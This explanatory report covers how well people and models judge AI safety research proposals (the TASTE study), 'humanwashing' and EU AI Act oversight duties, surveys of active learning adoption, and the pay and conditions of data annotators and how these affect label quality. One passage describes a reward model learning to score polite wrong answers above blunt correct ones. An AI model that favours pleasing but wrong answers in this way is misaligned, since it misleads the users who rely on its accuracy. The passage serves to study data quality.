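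Critiques work best when someone can confirm the fault, for instance by running the code. Research proposals are harder to judge because it may take months to find out whether the idea works. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers first scored the proposals for each question on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

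Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the team used the revised scores and kept only those that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some earlier disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and the estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%.

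The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model may have been little better than guessing, but it was probably worse than the researchers. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it got only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

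The human figure is also uncertain because it comes from picking a different researcher's score at random for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. All these numbers measure agreement with experts' opinions, since nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but their judgments scored near chance.

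Baig and colleagues note that some parts of safety research are easier to measure. In those parts, a model needs less judgment because it can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. People still have to decide which failures to measure and check that a lower deception score means less deception.

These results suggest using machines to find errors that a test or measurement can confirm, and saving people's time for judgments that nothing can yet confirm. Even for those judgments, relying on one expert's first opinion is risky, since agreement before discussion was 53%. Model graders have other weaknesses, such as a tendency to miss the improvement when an answer has been corrected after a user's complaint.

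### Human oversight on paper

Lawmakers and companies often respond to unreliable models by requiring a person to approve each decision. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when someone uses the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without showing what the person contributes. They compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are.

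In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green objected that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he found no good evidence that they can. Requiring oversight may then be worse than requiring nothing, because it creates "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

Suppose a benefits office wants to use a model that wrongly refuses one eligible applicant in ten. The public wouldn't accept the model deciding alone, so the office has a clerk approve its decisions. The clerk handles 200 a day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The clerk catches few of the mistakes, but the office can now use the model. When an applicant complains, the office can blame the clerk, the clerk can say the model recommended refusal, and the supplier can say a person made the final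 decision.

The applicant may also lose legal protection. EU data-protection law gives people special rights over decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation has a reason to add a person to the process even if that person changes nothing. Wilson and colleagues add that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role.

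Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against over-relying on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an organisation may need to check the current text for the date that applies to its kind of system.

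Whether such oversight works depends on conditions that the clerk in the example lacked. The experiments offer some evidence that people do better with enough time and information. Wen's evaluators often made mistakes when they had three minutes, but the answer key used to grade them came from three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. In *TASTE*, agreement rose after researchers discussed the proposals and set aside doubtful judgments. In the meta-analysis, combining people with AI helped on average when the people were better at the task than the AI, which is a reason to choose reviewers for their expertise.

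None of these studies tested reviewers' authority, but it matters because a clerk who has to justify every reversal to a manager, but can approve a refusal with one click, will correct fewer errors even if they notice just as many. Reviewing fewer cases may also achieve more than approving all of them. If the clerk spends the same working day on the 20 refusals most likely to be wrong, each gets more than 20 minutes, though the office then has to check a random sample of the others for errors that its selection missed.

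Green proposed requiring agencies to present evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. An office can collect some of it by mixing cases with known errors into the clerk's ordinary work. If the clerk catches 30 of 50 errors, the clerk's true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. At 60%, the clerk would still let through four wrongful refusals for every 100 eligible applicants. The office should also count how often the clerk overturns correct decisions, since a clerk who overturned every decision would catch all 50 errors.

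## Surveys and interviews with the people who do the work

Mixing known errors into a clerk's work shows how many the clerk misses, but not why. The clerk may be short of time, may not understand the rules, or may have learned that the manager dislikes reversals. Experiments seldom reveal such reasons, because the researchers set the instructions, the time limit and the pay. Surveys and interviews can reveal unpaid hours, rules that change halfway through a project, and methods a team considered but never tried. However, survey percentages depend heavily on who chooses to answer.

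Suppose 30% of a platform's workers think it treats them unfairly, and these workers are three times as likely as the rest to fill in a survey about working conditions. Then 56% of the answers will call the platform unfair. Collecting ten times as many answers in the same way would still give 56%.

A union's survey mostly reaches people who already know the union or follow its campaigns. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European study in which researchers instead posted a short survey as a task on the platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. This method reaches workers who have never heard of a union, but misses those who have quit or whose accounts the platform has suspended. Surveys sent to specialist mailing lists have a different bias, because people who care about a method are more likely to answer questions about it.

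### Why many researchers don't use active learning

In theory, active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels a team needs. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, asked people who build language-processing systems whether they use it. Their survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025, and 144 people completed it, most of them academics. Sixty-three respondents (44%) had used active learning, compared with 20% in a similar survey in 2009.

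Use of active learning may not have doubled, though. Romberg and colleagues emailed personal invitations to 601 people who had co-authored papers on the subject, so the 44% is probably too high for the field. They acknowledge this bias and compare the main complaints in the two surveys instead of treating the percentages as a trend.

Those complaints have changed surprisingly little. Active learning is still complicated to set up, its savings are hard to predict, and people find the software inadequate. Among respondents who had used other methods instead, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setup to take too much work, and 32% knew of no suitable tool. A quarter had never heard of active learning.

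The unpredictable savings are a problem because the team has to set up active learning before it knows how much labeling it will avoid. Suppose the method would save 2,000 labels that take 30 seconds each, or about 17 hours of annotation. If an engineer needs three working days to set it up, the team loses time overall. On some datasets active learning does no better than choosing examples at random, and the team can't easily tell beforehand whether its dataset is one of them.

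Users are less worried than they were in 2009 about annotators sitting idle while the model retrains between batches. More than half of those who have used the method now say they would accept a one-day wait.

Respondents also described 33 recent projects in which people did the labelling. They considered 91% of the projects successful, but thought active learning had been effective in only 67%. Of the 33 respondents, 28 would use active learning again. These answers are opinions about how much labelling was saved, because a team that labels only the examples its model selects never learns how many randomly chosen ones it would have needed. People whose projects failed early may also have been less inclined to answer.

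Nearly all respondents who had ever run short of labelled data (94%) said the shortage still holds the field back, and only 30% thought artificially generated data could solve the problem for their own tasks. Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so that share may well be higher today.

### Pay and conditions in the United States

The best-documented recent survey of American annotators is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a branch of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, doing jobs such as rating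 search results, checking facts and grading chatbots' answers.

| Subject | What workers reported |
|---|---|
| Pay | A median of $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week |
| Waiting for tasks | 66% waited at least three hours a week and 26% more than eight; only 30% received pay when there were no tasks |
| Training and tests | 26% received no pay for training, and 53% none for the tests that qualify them for a job |
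| Time limits | 69% had target times, and more than half of these workers said the targets were often too short for accurate work |
| Quality measures | 14% found them completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear |
| Suspension | 31% had experienced one, and 88% of these received no pay while it lasted |

Unpaid time greatly lowers real hourly pay. Someone who works 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour makes $435. If that person also spends eight unpaid hours at the computer waiting for tasks, the real rate is $11.76 an hour.

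The time limits can be impossible to meet honestly. One worker at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A careful worker who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Target times are common well beyond these contractors, and FES's *How is data work for AI counted* describes average handling time as one of the most widely used measures in data work.

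AWU-CWA and TechEquity campaign for better conditions, and people with complaints were probably more likely to answer the survey. Some of the report's figures also conflict. It says 86% of workers worry about meeting their financial responsibilities, but its figures for those who worry "often" and "sometimes" add up to 89%. The survey is good evidence that these problems occur at many contractors, but much weaker evidence of how common they are across the industry.

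*Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* measured pay from records of 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks, so its figures don't depend on anyone's memory. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and 4% earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. The average customer paid over $11 an hour, but the customers who paid least posted far more of the work. The results depended on how the study counted unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that customers then rejected. These figures are several years old and cover one platform, but they make the workers' complaints about unpaid time easier to believe.

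Even so, many of the American respondents wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours. Of those surveyed, 34% had a disability, and one interviewee had gone back to online work after catching Covid three times while working on a campus. Fairwork (2025), which rates platforms on how they treat workers, also observes that online work attracts people whom ordinary employers shut out because of where they live, a disability, discrimination or caring responsibilities. These workers lose more than others if a platform suspends them, because they have fewer other jobs to turn to.

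### Workers in other countries

Fairwork's earlier research covered workers in many countries. According to TIME, Fairwork found in 2023 that 250 workers on five platforms spent 26.8% of their working time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and taking tests. They earned an average of $2.15 an hour, which would have been about $2.94 if only paid time were counted.

Kenya is a major centre for this work. In December 2025, Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers there for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The workers reported low pay and no extra compensation for looking at graphic content. Some said they worked directly for large technology companies, which matters because companies often leave responsibility for conditions to their contractors. Respondents came from a workers' collective's messaging channel, so the survey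 has much the same bias as the American one. The questionnaire was also in English. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) used focus groups in Arabic, which may have reached people who would have ignored an English form, though it recruited participants on social media.

In Europe, annotators are often highly educated. The Left (2024), a group in the European Parliament, published a study of nine countries that included 577 questionnaires. The median respondent was 27, and highly educated people were heavily overrepresented. The survey posted on the platforms also found many highly educated workers, including migrants and people caring for relatives. The two studies recruited differently, so recruitment is unlikely to explain why both found this.

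### Professionals who train models

Language models now do much of the routine labelling, and AI companies increasingly pay professionals to write example answers and scoring criteria. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier find the experts and sell their work to AI companies. According to *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026), the workforce includes office workers facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

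Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. So most of them either earn much less than $100 an hour or get very little work.

Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these workers for The Verge, in a feature that Longreads summarises. Some write a request that the current model fails to answer properly, then a checklist that defines a good answer, then the ideal answer. Others grade answers against the checklists, or grade the checklists. A playwright told Dzieza that the work paid $10,000 a month.

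The work can stop without warning. One writer's first project paused two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people were tagging videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited thousands of them to a new project that paid $16 an hour and turned out to be the same job. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that this is "project based contract work" that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

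Some of the interruptions come from the way developers improve models. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders a batch of examples from chemists. The chemists then wait while the developer trains on the batch and tests the result. The developer may next want more chemistry, only organic chemistry, or biology. It makes sense for the developer to buy only the data it needs, but the chemists are independent contractors and are not paid while they wait.

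Workers can also lose their jobs as the models they train improve. A linguist who had written checklists for a year found it harder and harder to think of questions that the models failed. His output fell from three or four checklists a week to one at best, the project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza. In the American survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. However, one senior rater in the same survey expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates.

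### How working conditions could affect the data

Hurried annotators can make mistakes even when they know the rules, and they may avoid the hardest examples. More than 60% of the American workers with target times said they sometimes skipped a task or passed it on because they didn't have enough time. If nobody else picks those tasks up, the training data will contain too few difficult cases, even if every label is correct.

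Time pressure can also lead workers to use chatbots. Mercor cut one retail expert's target from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, and she began asking chatbots to help write her questions. Brokers forbid this, and OpenAI contractors have reportedly lost their jobs over it (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026). But one rater of Google's AI told an interviewer that his instructions were to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when he didn't know something. A rater who does this may approve mistakes that the company is paying him to find.

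When the rules are unclear, annotators have to guess. Suppose a codebook doesn't explain how to compare a polite wrong answer with a blunt correct one. If annotators all guess that their reviewers like politeness, a reward model trained on their choices will score polite wrong answers above blunt correct ones, and the team won't be able to tell from the annotators' high agreement that a rule is missing. Several workers said that reviewers rejected their work without explanation, which leaves them to guess at the reviewer's taste.

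Some annotators have to judge subjects they don't know. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* mentions people without medical experience who had to review videos of surgery. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they understood instead. Raters could still judge the writing usefully, but one who can judge only the grammar of an answer about drug doses may give a dangerous answer a high score.

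Companies with high turnover lose knowledge that was never written in the codebook. The experts in the tutoring project took six months to settle the difficult cases, and a company that dismisses its annotators after each batch has to repeat such work unless someone has recorded the decisions. The American workers had been with their employer for a median of one year, and confidentiality agreements limited what they could tell their next employer.

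Annotators are often the first to notice a bad rule, but they may have nobody to tell. A television producer working for Mercor told Dzieza that when people asked for guidance, a manager might reply with a picture of a dog rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." The replacement for the Meta project opened without the old project's help channels. An American fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the unusable work. Nobody has checked that figure, but a company could by having experts sort a sample of rejected labels into careless mistakes and reasonable readings of an unclear rule.

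*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews research in which teams at some companies tried to improve conditions for annotators by revising their pay, offering mental-health support and making it easier for annotators and engineers to talk to each other.

#### What an experiment has measured

Workers' accounts make these effects plausible, but measuring them requires changing a condition and comparing the labels. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) reports such an experiment with 307 annotators who labelled images. Some received clear, detailed rules, some received incomplete rules, and some received only a vague standard, like a law against "excessive" speed instead of a limit of 55 miles an hour. Within each group, some annotators received only the base pay of £4.50, while others could also earn £3 for accuracy.

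Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with a vague standard, while a bonus raised accuracy by 3%. Annotators who had both were the most accurate, at about 87%. Those with clear rules also found their instructions more helpful and had trouble with fewer images. The researchers calculated that clear rules were a cheaper way to raise accuracy than the bonus.

Pay may still matter, because a one-off bonus for accuracy in a short task is very different from a wage that lets an experienced annotator stay for years. The experiment also did not test whether time limits, suspensions or job insecurity damage data, so that claim still rests on what workers say. A company could test time limits by giving a randomly chosen half of its annotators more time and comparing both halves' labels with an expert's.

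Comparing published datasets could also help, if their creators say enough about the annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines what papers from 2018 to 2025 report about annotators' recruitment, training and pay. It uses a separate category for papers that mention payment without giving the amount.

In Laux and colleagues' study, the most accurate group took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group, which had vague instructions and no bonus. For 100,000 images, that is 94 hours instead of 72. A manager who set the target time at the fastest group's speed would save 22 hours of pay but would mark the most accurate annotators as too slow.
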